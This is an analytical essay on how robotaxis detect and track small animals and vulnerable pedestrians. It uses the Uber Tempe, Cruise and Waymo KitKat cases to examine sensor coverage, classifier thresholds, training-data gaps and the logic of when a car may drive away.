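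Farming research has produced evidence on detecting smaller animals, because mowing machines kill many that hide in the grass. In *Automated Detection and Recognition of Wildlife Using Thermal Cameras* (2014), Peter Christiansen and colleagues filmed fields with a thermal camera pointed straight down from a lift. Their software picked out hot spots in each frame, described how the heat was distributed across each one, and compared the result with labelled examples. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of animals recognised and the share of other objects correctly rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

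| Height of the camera | Single frames | With tracking over time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 metres | 84.7% | 93.3% |
| 10 to 20 metres | 75.2% | 77.7% |

Following a hot spot over several frames helped a lot at close range, but much less from higher up, where each animal covered fewer pixels. Range matters because a car has to detect a cat at least 15 metres away to stop from 25 mph. Today's neural networks would do better than the software of 2014, and a car can also use lidar to confirm that a warm patch has a solid shape. But detection would be harder from a car moving at 25 mph than from the camera in the field, and harder over tarmac, which stores more of the sun's heat than grass does.

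Thermal cameras and lidar complement each other well for detecting animals. A warm drain cover can look like an animal in a thermal image, but lidar shows that it is flat. If lidar gets only two returns from a kitten, they could be mistaken for a leaf, but the thermal camera can help distinguish the two because a leaf is seldom warmer than the air at night. A designer concerned mainly with detecting small animals in the dark would probably choose this pair over additional ordinary cameras.

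### The hopping kangaroo

A car can misjudge its distance from an animal even when the animal is large and clearly visible. In 2017 David Pickett, the technical manager of Volvo Australia, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that kangaroos were confusing the company's system for detecting large animals. Volvo had developed the system in Sweden, where the animals to avoid include moose. The system used the ground as a reference point, so a kangaroo appeared farther away in mid-hop and closer when it landed.

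The error follows from simple geometry. A single camera doesn't measure distance, but if the road is flat, the software can work it out from how far below the horizon the animal's feet appear. Let *H* be the height of the camera, *z* the true distance and *e* the height of the feet above the road. A line from the camera past the feet then meets the road at

*z*′ = *zH*/(*H* − *e*)

and the software takes *z*′ for the distance. With the camera 1.4 metres up and the kangaroo 30 metres away, a hop of half a metre makes the kangaroo appear to be 47 metres away. When it lands, the estimate jumps back by 17 metres. Software that calculates speed from these positions would conclude that the animal had first fled and then charged at the car. A cat jumping off a low wall causes a smaller error of the same kind. With its feet 20 cm up, it appears to be 35 metres away instead of 30.

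Software can also estimate distance from how large an animal looks, but this requires the animal's actual size. A kitten 12 cm tall at 15 metres looks as tall as a 25 cm cat at 31 metres. If the software classifies the kitten as a grown cat, it will calculate that the car has twice as much room to brake as it does. Lidar avoids both mistakes because it measures distance directly. Two cameras spaced apart can also avoid them. A single camera on a moving car can do so if the software compares successive frames, although this is harder if the animal is also moving.

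In a 2018 study, Khaled Saleh, Mohammed Hossny and Saeid Nahavandi tried to detect kangaroos from distance measurements. Pictures of kangaroos in traffic were scarce, so they generated 17,000 artificial depth images, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour, and trained a neural network on some of them. It reached an average precision of 92% on the artificial test images, though simulated kangaroos are probably easier to detect than live ones. The researchers also reported good results on real recordings without further training.

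### Deciding where and when not to drive

If the sensors don't detect a kitten, the car's planner has nothing to decide. The operator can still protect the kitten beforehand by limiting the hours, the places or the speed at which its cars drive in the dark. The expected number of animals that the cars hit is

*A* = *m* × *e* × *q*

where *m* is the distance driven in the dark, *e* the number of animals they meet per mile, and *q* the chance of hitting one that they meet. Shorter hours reduce *m*, avoiding certain streets reduces *e*, and driving more slowly reduces *q*.

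This helps answer an objection to Musk's explanation. *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats a point from Lambert's article that the sun was setting in Austin just after 7 p.m., so it was no darker at 11 than at 10. That is true, so *q* was the same in both hours, but *m* depends on how long the cars drive in the dark. If darkness begins at 7.30, closing at 10 allows two and a half hours of driving in the dark, and closing at 1 a.m. allows five and a half. With the same number of cars on the road throughout, the later closing time more than doubles *m*, the number of animals they meet in the dark.

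The objection shows that a closing time is a crude way to protect animals. The service opens at 6 a.m., which is more than an hour before sunrise in Austin in early October. In December it gets dark there before 6.30 p.m. If the aim is to protect grey kittens on grey tarmac, it would make more sense to base the limit on how much light each street has than on the time of day.

Street lighting seems to matter. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. The system cut pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall, but she found no benefit in the dark on roads without street lights. These were ordinary cars with human drivers. A cat is far smaller than a person, so small animals on unlit roads are likely to benefit even less from such systems. An operator could keep its cars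 on lit streets after sunset, though this would mean some detours. Tesla already plans to screen its routes for dangerous railway crossings, according to Price, and it could also screen them for unlit lanes or places where many stray cats live.

Driving more slowly may be the best choice for passengers, since they can still get home. The highest speed from which a car can stop within a detection distance *R* is

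*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aR*) − *at*

With the same half-second reaction time and hard braking as before, a car that can detect a kitten 30 metres away can stop in time from speeds of up to 39 mph. If darkness cuts that distance to 15 metres, the limit falls to 25 mph, and at 10 metres it is 20 mph. A car with better sensors could therefore drive faster at night without putting animals in more danger. These limits assume that the kitten is already in the road, so they give less protection to one that darts out from the kerb.

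Setting each of these limits is a moral decision. When Tesla's managers choose a closing time, they accept that cars on the road until then may kill some animals that the sensors miss, and they judge that the rides are worth it. Managers can decide this more carefully in advance than anyone could in the half-second before a collision, because they have time to study test results and consult people outside the company. But they also have an incentive to close later, because each extra hour brings in fares and the owner of a dead cat may never find out which car hit it. It would help if operators published how often their cars fail to detect a cat-sized dummy on a dark road, and at what distance.

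Closing early can also endanger other people and animals, because someone who can't get a robotaxi at midnight may take a taxi with a human driver, or drive home tired or drunk. Closing early protects kittens only if whatever people use instead is less likely to run them over.

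## How a self-driving car decides that something is a person or an animal

A self-driving car identifies what its sensors detect using a classifier, a neural network that engineers train on labelled examples. People label recordings of real drives by drawing a box round each object and choosing its category from a fixed list. The network predicts each object's category, and a training program compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the network so that the correct category scores a little higher next time. After millions of adjustments, the network can usually recognise a pedestrian who was not in the recordings.

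For each object, the network computes a score *z* for every category on the list. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If an object scores 4 for pedestrian, 2 for bicycle and 1 for car, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. The highest probability is the confidence score, and the software ignores detections that score below a threshold. As with the ladybird detector, the choice of threshold matters a lot. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested a general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-S, on photographs of European streets. It missed 6% of the pedestrians when they accepted every detection, and 62% when they required a confidence of at least 75%.

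### Fifty-two animals

Training reduces the network's total error, so categories with few examples have little influence on the result. A common measure of the error on one object is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct category. The nuScenes recordings contain 1,166,187 labelled boxes, according to the data card *NuScenes Dataset*, and 787 of them show animals. A network that gave the correct category a probability of 1% for every animal would add 787 × 4.6, or about 3,600, to the total error. Raising the average probability for the 493,322 car boxes from 95% to 96% would reduce the total by about 5,200, which is more than the network could gain by learning to recognise every animal perfectly.

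Counting boxes also overstates the number of animals, because the same cat gets a new box every half-second. *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) counted the individual animals.

| Category | Boxes | Separate individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 27,701 |
| Adult | 208,240 | 10,690 |
| Child | 2,066 | 141 |
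| Pushchair | 1,072 | 63 |
| Animal | 787 | 52 |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 18 |

Of the 52 animals, 49 are in the training set and 3 are in the validation set, which researchers use to check how well a network has learned. Three are too few to measure how well it recognises animals, and the validation set has no wheelchairs. The animals include cats, rats, dogs and birds, which have very different shapes. Liu, Dong and colleagues left animals out when developing a method for learning rare categories from about ten examples each, because the animals vary so much.

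The designers of the nuScenes detection task merged similar categories and removed those with fewer than 10,000 labels, according to the 2020 supplement to *nuScenes*. Children were kept as part of "pedestrian", while animals, wheelchairs and pushchairs became "void". Removing labels can do more harm than failing to teach the network a category. If an object appears in a training scene without a label, the network learns to treat it as background, as Liu, Dong and colleagues point out.

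Other researchers have made similar choices. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) removed animals from a related set of images because they were rare. In *DrivIng* (2026), a newer collection of drives, animals are among the two rarest categories, and none of the labelled ones appear at dusk, when many animals are active. *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) notes that researchers still use many of the standards nuScenes set.

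Many networks first learn from COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday photographs, which has 80 categories. Ten are animals: bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe. A network with this list has no category for deer, foxes, hedgehogs or kangaroos.

The animal counts in public datasets show that academic benchmarks give researchers little reason to improve animal detection. The number of animals that Waymo's or Tesla's software has learned from can't be inferred from these counts, because robotaxi companies train on their own recordings, which are much larger and mostly private.

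Engineers can train the network on rare examples more often, or give errors on them more weight. All the top entries in the 2019 nuScenes detection challenge used some method of this kind, according to *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). But repeating the same 49 animals a hundred times adds no new animals to the training data, and it may make the network worse at recognizing common categories.

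A more promising approach is to use a model trained on data from outside driving. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combined a lidar detector with OWLv2, a model trained on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text. Average precision for children rose to 29.8 out of 100, from 5.3 and 8.8 with two earlier methods. For adults it was 90.7. The gap between children and adults is partly due to the test counting a child labelled "adult" as an error, although a car would brake for either. When the researchers replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on driving images, the score for the rarest group of categories fell from 27.6 to 12.2. The full system is too slow to run in a moving car, so Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings or training a smaller model to imitate it.

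### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The car was a modified Volvo with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

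| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
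| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her category, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It takes at least two positions to calculate a speed, so after each change the software treated her as stationary. When the category stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed a goal typical of that category, such as a bicycle continuing along its lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. Two positions a second apart would have shown that something was crossing the road at walking pace.

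Even classifying the person correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It had to rely on their measured movement to predict that they would cross, and it could do this only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians.

The car had enough room to stop. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it would have needed about 39 metres with the half-second reaction time and hard braking assumed earlier.

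The software only detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph. If the car had started braking at 7 m/s² when the delay began, and the brakes had reached full force at once, it would have hit her at about 17 mph.

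The NTSB found that the operator had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It did not treat the software as the main cause. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight, and noted that drugs may have impaired Herzberg's judgement. Uber disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

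Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with new software. It kept an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's category, allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, and braked without the one-second delay, even if braking could only soften the impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on, two employees rode in each car, and Uber limited tests to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and stopped the car in time. This result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in that crash.

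The NTSB also asked the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to act on companies that test self-driving cars. NHTSA's reply (2020) quoted a recommendation to impose a new requirement on these companies, and in 2021 the agency ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Other developers seldom publish how their software tracks objects, so it is harder to tell how many of them changed it.

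### People whom detectors miss more often

A detector can perform well on average and still miss some groups of people more often than others. Brandao (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that leading detectors were worse at detecting children, missing them about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, according to a summary by Khoshkdahan and colleagues. Children are smaller in the picture and rarer in the training data.

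In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on four sets of images and again found that they were significantly worse at detecting children than adults. They found differences between men and women at night, but no overall gap between people with light and dark skin. In 2019, Benjamin Wilson and colleagues had reported that precision was 2.8% lower for people with darker skin in poor light. The two results are compatible, because a gap that appears only in poor light may not show up in an average over all conditions.

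Posture also affects whether a detector finds a pedestrian. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities, and sorted the pedestrians by posture using the marked positions of their joints. With a confidence threshold of 25%, the detectors missed 22% of the pedestrians on average. The table compares pairs of groups.

| Harder to detect | Easier to detect | Difference in miss rate, in percentage points |
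|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
| Arms straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | The same joint visible | 21.1 |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | The same joint visible | 12.2 |
| An eye, an ear or the nose hidden | The same part visible | 4.7 |

The side view is the most worrying posture because someone seen from the side is often crossing in front of the car. Parked cars also hide legs more than heads. But these tests used single photographs, while a car sees people in many successive frames and may also have lidar. The best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed only 5.6% at the same threshold and had the smallest gaps. This suggests that much of the unfairness shrinks as detectors improve, although the gaps would remain if detectors improved mainly on easy cases.

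There is much less evidence on people who use wheelchairs, walking frames or canes. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers in a Montreal car park and labelled more than 28,000 images with nine categories of pedestrian. They trained seven detectors on some of the images and tested them on the rest. The best reached a mean average precision of 49.5 out of 100, and the worst 27.8. Confusing one category with another also lowers this score, so 49.5 doesn't mean that the best detector missed half the wheelchair users. The volunteers were graduate students playing the roles, and the camera was on a pole 4 metres high, so the study is better evidence of how well detectors tell mobility aids apart than of what a robotaxi would miss.

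Recognising mobility aids can help a car even if it brakes for everyone. A person with a walking frame may need more time to cross than the software allows, and someone in a wheelchair can't step back onto a high kerb.

### Avoiding things without naming them

The main remedy for a bad classifier is to make the car avoid any solid object in its way, which doesn't require identifying the object. The software groups lidar returns from above the road surface and follows each group from one sweep to the next. It calculates the group's speed and direction from its change in position. If the group is going to be in the car's way when the car gets there, the planner slows the car or steers it clear.

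Uber's car had a category for unknown objects, but this didn't save Herzberg. The software treated anything classified as "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. For such a category to work, the software must keep each unknown object's history of movement and predict where it is going.

*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025), which discusses automated driving in a setting with rail vehicles, argues that classification by machine learning is not yet ready for licensing, so quick decisions should depend on whether an obstacle is there, not on what it is. It therefore represents people, animals and stray objects as cubes with edges between 0.5 and 3 metres. This makes testing much simpler, but even the smallest cube is about twice as tall as a cat.

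Cameras need a different method because softmax has no output for an object that fits none of the categories. Suppose a hedgehog scores 6 for road surface, 2 for pedestrian and 1 for car. Softmax turns these scores into 98% confidence that the hedgehog is road surface. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes how a detector may either miss an unfamiliar object or confidently give it a familiar label.

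Researchers test for this by training a network on ordinary street scenes and then showing it objects that were not in them. One widely used test set, Lost and Found, contains photographs of real obstacles on roads. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) measured the share of obstacle pixels that three networks mistook for drivable ground in the set's 1,111 test images. Two standard networks got 60% and 69% wrong. The third, which used a new method, got 35% wrong. The new method measures confidence by how closely the features of a patch resemble those of known categories, so a patch that resembles none of them gets low confidence. All three networks had trained on only 200 street images, so a commercial system should do much better, but the comparison shows how much the choice of confidence measure can matter.

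Low confidence can itself serve as a warning. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026), researchers put animals on the road in front of a system that had never been trained on them. The system failed to detect any of them, but its measured uncertainty rose whenever an animal was ahead. The researchers used high uncertainty to trigger a second program, which reasoned about the scene and could identify animals that the detector had missed.

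The drawback is false alarms, since a plastic bag or a heap of leaves is also an unknown object. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a two-stage method for reducing them. The software first looks for gaps in the area it recognises as road, because an object on the road leaves a gap there. A model trained on images and captions then examines each gap and discards those with an ordinary explanation. The method had the best average precision on a version of the Lost and Found test.

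Such tests count pixels in photographs, so they don't measure how often a car would brake for a bag. A fleet could make many needless stops even if each car seldom made one. In an invented example, a car meets a bag or a heap of leaves in its lane every 50 miles and brakes hard for one in 20. That is one needless stop per 1,000 miles, or 1,000 a week for a fleet that drives a million miles a week. Each stop carries some risk that another vehicle will hit the car from behind.

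A little evidence comes from Uber, which had introduced its one-second delay to prevent needless braking and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay. However, the company was then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, where a car has more time to recheck what it has detected than it does at 45 mph.

### What a rule about persons protects

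A rule that a car must never hit a person protects only people whom the software classifies as people. It would not have helped Herzberg in Tempe, because the software had classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Similarly, a rule about animals would not protect a cat that the network has learned to treat as background.

A self-driving car may follow a sound rule but get the facts wrong, like a human driver who mistakes someone in dark clothes for a shadow. We often excuse the driver, but a company has a much weaker excuse if it measured its software's errors before the cars went on the road, or could have. Every car with the same software is also prone to the same mistake, and the people endangered may be mostly children or wheelchair users.

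The rule protects more people if it uses all the probabilities and not just the most likely category. The formula for stopping for a ladybird, *q* × *H* > *C*, extends to this case. The car adds up probability times harm over all the categories *k*, and brakes if the total exceeds the cost of braking:

Σ *q*ₖ*H*ₖ > *C*

Suppose the classifier gives an object a 90% chance of being a bag, 9% of being a cat and 1% of being a crouching child. A car that acts on the most likely category drives on. If the car uses the formula instead, the 1% chance of a child is enough to make it brake, unless braking is extremely dangerous.

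This works only if the probabilities are reasonable, and for unfamiliar objects they may not be. The classifier might give a child in a dinosaur costume a probability close to zero of being a person. The car therefore needs a default that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as treating every solid object above a certain size as a possible person until there is good evidence that it is harmless to hit. Whoever sets the minimum size decides which creatures the default protects. A minimum height of half a metre would exclude both cats and adults lying in the road.

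## When a creature is under or beside the car

Braking for every solid object protects only what the sensors can detect, and a robotaxi may have no sensors covering the road beneath it. A vehicle's near field is the space within about half a metre of it, including the space underneath. In San Francisco, one robotaxi moved off with a woman under it in 2023, and another moved off with a cat under it in 2025.

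### The death of KitKat

KitKat was a tabby who lived at Randa's Market, a corner shop on 16th Street. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, he walked off the pavement and under the front of a Waymo that was waiting for passengers. Meg Brigman, who had petted him earlier that night, crouched down and tried to lure him out. According to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), he retreated towards the back of the car. She moved away, the car pulled out, and a rear tyre hit him. He died soon afterwards at an emergency vet's.

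Waymo first said that "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". In December the shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, released his security camera footage. Mission Local (2025) reported that it shows the cat under the car for about 25 seconds before the car moved. Two witnesses had already told the paper that the cat sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds before going under it.

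The local news site SFist defended Waymo's account because KitKat did run under the car before it drove off. But Waymo's statement said this happened as the car was leaving. The difference matters because nobody could do much about a cat that darts under a moving car, whereas 25 seconds is enough time for almost any precaution.

Waymo's spokeswoman, Katherine Barna, told The New York Times that the car's video matched the order of events in the shop's footage. She said the company left the woman out of its statement to avoid suggesting she was to blame. That is considerate, but it doesn't explain the wording about the car pulling away. Barna also confirmed that Waymo's cars have no sensors underneath. She said the company designs them to have no blind spots around the sides, and that human drivers can't see the road beneath their cars either.

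### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal stopped in front of an oncoming Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise (2024) later released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached. The safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines. The main events were these:

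| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The Cruise car's software starts tracking the woman as a pedestrian |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −2.0 | The software drops her track, and afterwards tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering because something is in the way |
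| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The car moved off again because its software had miscalculated the woman's position. After a collision, Cruise's software either stopped the car immediately or pulled it over, depending partly on where the car had been hit. It determined this from tracking data recorded just before the impact. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidars could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the software failed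 to detect this because of an error in its map. Cruise described the map error as a contributing factor, not a leading cause.

Exponent found that, when choosing how to respond to a collision, the software treated everything like a pedestrian except vehicles and other large objects. Recognising her more reliably as a person would therefore not have changed this choice. The software needed information about where she was.

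A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time she was under the car. The software detected them briefly but didn't track them. It could have driven the car as much as 100 feet, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. The car stopped sooner by luck, which spared her worse injuries. Her leg made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and a check meant to protect against mechanical trouble registered this as a faulty sensor.

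Exponent also suggested that the car might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the first collision, but its own figures make this doubtful. One second after the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 15 metres from where it would hit her. At 17.6 mph it could have stopped in about 4.5 metres with the hard braking assumed earlier, plus a metre or two for the brakes to respond. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more plausible, because people take two to three seconds to react to a surprise at night.

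Cruise told the regulator in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that updated software would have kept the car still. It estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week would have one every 10 to 100 weeks. The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams had asked whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect people close to or under them. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, quoted in The Autopian (2024), Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and he and a colleague decided against grounding the cars.

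Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where everyone near or possibly under it is, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. When a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already dragging her. Waiting can block a lane, and Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded Cruise cars may have influenced the design. In this case, a delay of a few seconds would have caused little disruption.

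Both cars moved off from a standstill over a living body, even though their sensors had detected the woman earlier and had probably detected KitKat. The Cruise car had just hit the woman and still had her legs in view, but its software misinterpreted that evidence. KitKat may have been completely out of the Waymo's view. Because the Waymo hadn't hit anything before it moved off, Cruise's remedy of staying put after a collision would not have protected him.

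### How software keeps or drops a hidden object

Tracking software keeps a record, called a track, of each object's position, speed and category. Several times a second, it predicts where the object should be now, looks for a new detection nearby, and corrects the record. If it finds none, it can continue the track for a while on predictions alone, so a pedestrian who passes behind a lamp post stays in the car's model of the street. But it has to delete tracks eventually, or the car would brake for people who have already left.

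One way to decide is to estimate the probability *r* that the object is still there. Let *d* be the chance that the sensors would detect it if it were. After a sweep that finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

*r*′ = *r*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *rd*)

Suppose *r* starts at 95% for a cat on the open road, where *d* is 90%. Three empty sweeps lower *r* to 66%, then 16%, then 2%. At ten sweeps a second, this takes less than a third of a second, and it is correct because a cat in the open would have shown up. Under the car, *d* is zero, so *r*′ equals *r*, which stays at 95% however many sweeps find nothing. Software that applies the open-road value of *d* to the space beneath the car will delete its record of a cat that is still there.

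The cat might also leave without the sensors detecting it. If there is a 1% chance of this each second, the chance that it is still under the car after 25 seconds is 74%, which is far too high for the car to drive off.

To keep that chance low, the sensors have to cover the ground right beside the car, which a sensor on the roof can't do alone. If it is at height *H*, and the edge of the roof is at height *h* and a horizontal distance *s* away, the roof hides a creature of height *c* that is within

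*x* = *s*(*h* − *c*)/(*H* − *h*)

of that edge, measured along the ground. With the sensor 2 metres up, and the roof edge 1.6 metres up and 70 cm away, a cat 25 cm tall is hidden within about 2.4 metres. This is one reason for fitting short-range sensors lower down.

*The Death of KitKat* (2025), an article in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, expresses more doubt than Waymo does about how well sensors detect things close to a car. It points out that lidars typically can't resolve anything closer than 30 to 50 cm, and that radar struggles to detect still or slow-moving things at close range. Waymo may still be right about its own cars, since a sensor on one corner can cover the area too close to a sensor on another.

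The article argues that robotaxis tend to hit animals at the kerb, where the cars pick up and drop off passengers. It bases this on three cases, which it acknowledges are too few to be statistically significant. SFist reported that another Waymo killed a small dog a few weeks after KitKat's death, but that dog had run into the street, so the case doesn't fit the pattern. The better reason to worry about the space under and beside the car is that a toddler, or a person who has fallen over, can be there too.

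Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, has a simpler explanation for KitKat's death. In a Mission Local (2025) article published the week after, she said that robotaxis have no "object permanence", the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. She said the cars immediately forget whatever goes under them because they "don't have a memory". The Autopian had already made a similar criticism of Cruise, noting that babies have this understanding at four months.

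Cummings's claim is wrong if taken literally. The Cruise car tracked the woman for 36 seconds before losing her, which it couldn't have done without storing her earlier positions. Uber's test car in Tempe also stored earlier positions, though its software didn't always use them. The claim is much more convincing if it is limited to the space under and just in front of a car. Cruise's software lost track of the woman when she was a few feet away and had just been hit by another car, and then failed to connect her with the legs in its camera image.

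The claim is harder to test in KitKat's case. The Waymo's software may never have detected him, or it may have deleted his track when he went under the car. It may also have wrongly classified him as gone, or kept his track while the planner gave no weight to a cat. A longer memory would have helped only if the software had deleted his track. The car's recorded data could show what happened, and Cummings wants Waymo to disclose whether the car detected an impact and alerted a remote operator.

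Cummings also said that a human driver could have seen the cat go under the car and checked before leaving, but that depends on where the cat was. The formula for the roof sensor also works for a driver looking over a bonnet. If the driver's eyes are 1.35 metres above the ground, and the front edge of the bonnet is 95 cm high and 2 metres ahead of them, the bonnet hides a cat within 3.5 metres of the bumper. A driver might have noticed KitKat crossing the pavement, but would have been much more likely to notice Brigman.

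### Why a crouching bystander is evidence

When someone kneels in front of a parked car and peers under it, something is quite likely to be there. In an invented example, 1 in 10,000 cars about to leave the kerb has an animal or a person underneath. A passer-by crouches to look under one in five of these cars, but under only 1 in 10,000 of the others. By Bayes' rule, the crouching raises the probability that something is there from 0.01% to about 17%. A 17% chance of killing a cat, let alone a child, easily justifies a ten-second delay.

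Brigman thinks a human driver would have stopped and asked her what was wrong. The Waymo seems to have responded to her only as an obstacle. Barna says the car pulled away once the pedestrian had moved out of its path, though that didn't mean the danger had passed.

Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies vehicle technology, told The New York Times that Waymos can interpret a police officer's hand signals, but the car probably couldn't tell that Brigman's behaviour might mean something was wrong. Officers use a fairly small set of gestures, and they intend drivers to understand them. Someone who crouches beside a car may be tying a shoelace, and engineers have far fewer recordings of people looking for cats than of police gestures.

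Even so, a car can respond sensibly without identifying why someone is crouching. It could stay put for ten seconds after anyone crouches within a metre of it, which would cause a short delay whenever someone ties a shoelace there. A parked car also has time to run large image models that are too slow for driving. Such a model could probably distinguish a person looking under the car from one tying a shoelace, though an operator would need to test this on real streets.

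Sound is less promising. Waymo (2026) describes its cars' outside microphones as a way to detect sirens and railway crossings, which are loud and distinctive. Shouts are harder to interpret, because people outside bars at midnight shout for many reasons. Brigman considered screaming or hitting one of the cameras but froze, and she had no way of knowing whether either would work.

### What operators could change at the kerb

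Zeidan and Brigman suggested fitting sensors under the car. Industry experts told Mission Local that these would soon get too dirty to work, and Changing Lanes adds that snow and knocks against kerbs would damage or block them. This is a strong objection to relying on such sensors while driving, but a weaker one to using them before departure, because the parked car needs a clear view for only a few seconds and a shutter could protect the lens the rest of the time. If the lens still got dirty, the software could detect this and make the car leave more cautiously. The sensors would still add to the cost of each car and its cleaning, and litter would cause false alarms. In late 2025 the newsletter's author knew of no under-car sensors that Waymo or its competitor Zoox had announced since the Cruise crash.

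A self-driving car needs no new equipment to remember that an animal went under it. If the animal's track ends at the edge of the car, the planner can keep the car stopped until the sensors detect the animal leaving. Sometimes the animal will leave undetected and the passengers will wait unnecessarily, so there has to be a time limit, after which a remote worker checks the cameras or the car creeps forward. This method can't protect an animal that the sensors never detected.

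Changing Lanes discusses limiting the car to about 5 km/h for the first three metres. The table shows the effect of this limit when a cat is lying 1 metre in front of a tyre, assuming that the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s² towards a target speed of 25 mph.

| Speed limit when leaving | Time until the tyre reaches the cat | Delay to the journey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 seconds | None |
| 5 km/h for 3 metres | 1.2 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
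| 1 km/h for 1 metre | 3.7 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

The 5 km/h limit barely helps this cat, because a car starting from rest takes about as long to cover the first metre without the limit. Creeping at 1 km/h gives the cat three times as long to escape. According to the newsletter, cautious departures could block buses and cycle lanes, and drivers behind might run into a car that hesitates, but its example is a car that scans for 15 seconds before crawling away. A 3.4-second delay is much easier to defend, particularly if the car creeps only when it has lost track of an animal or someone has been crouching beside it.

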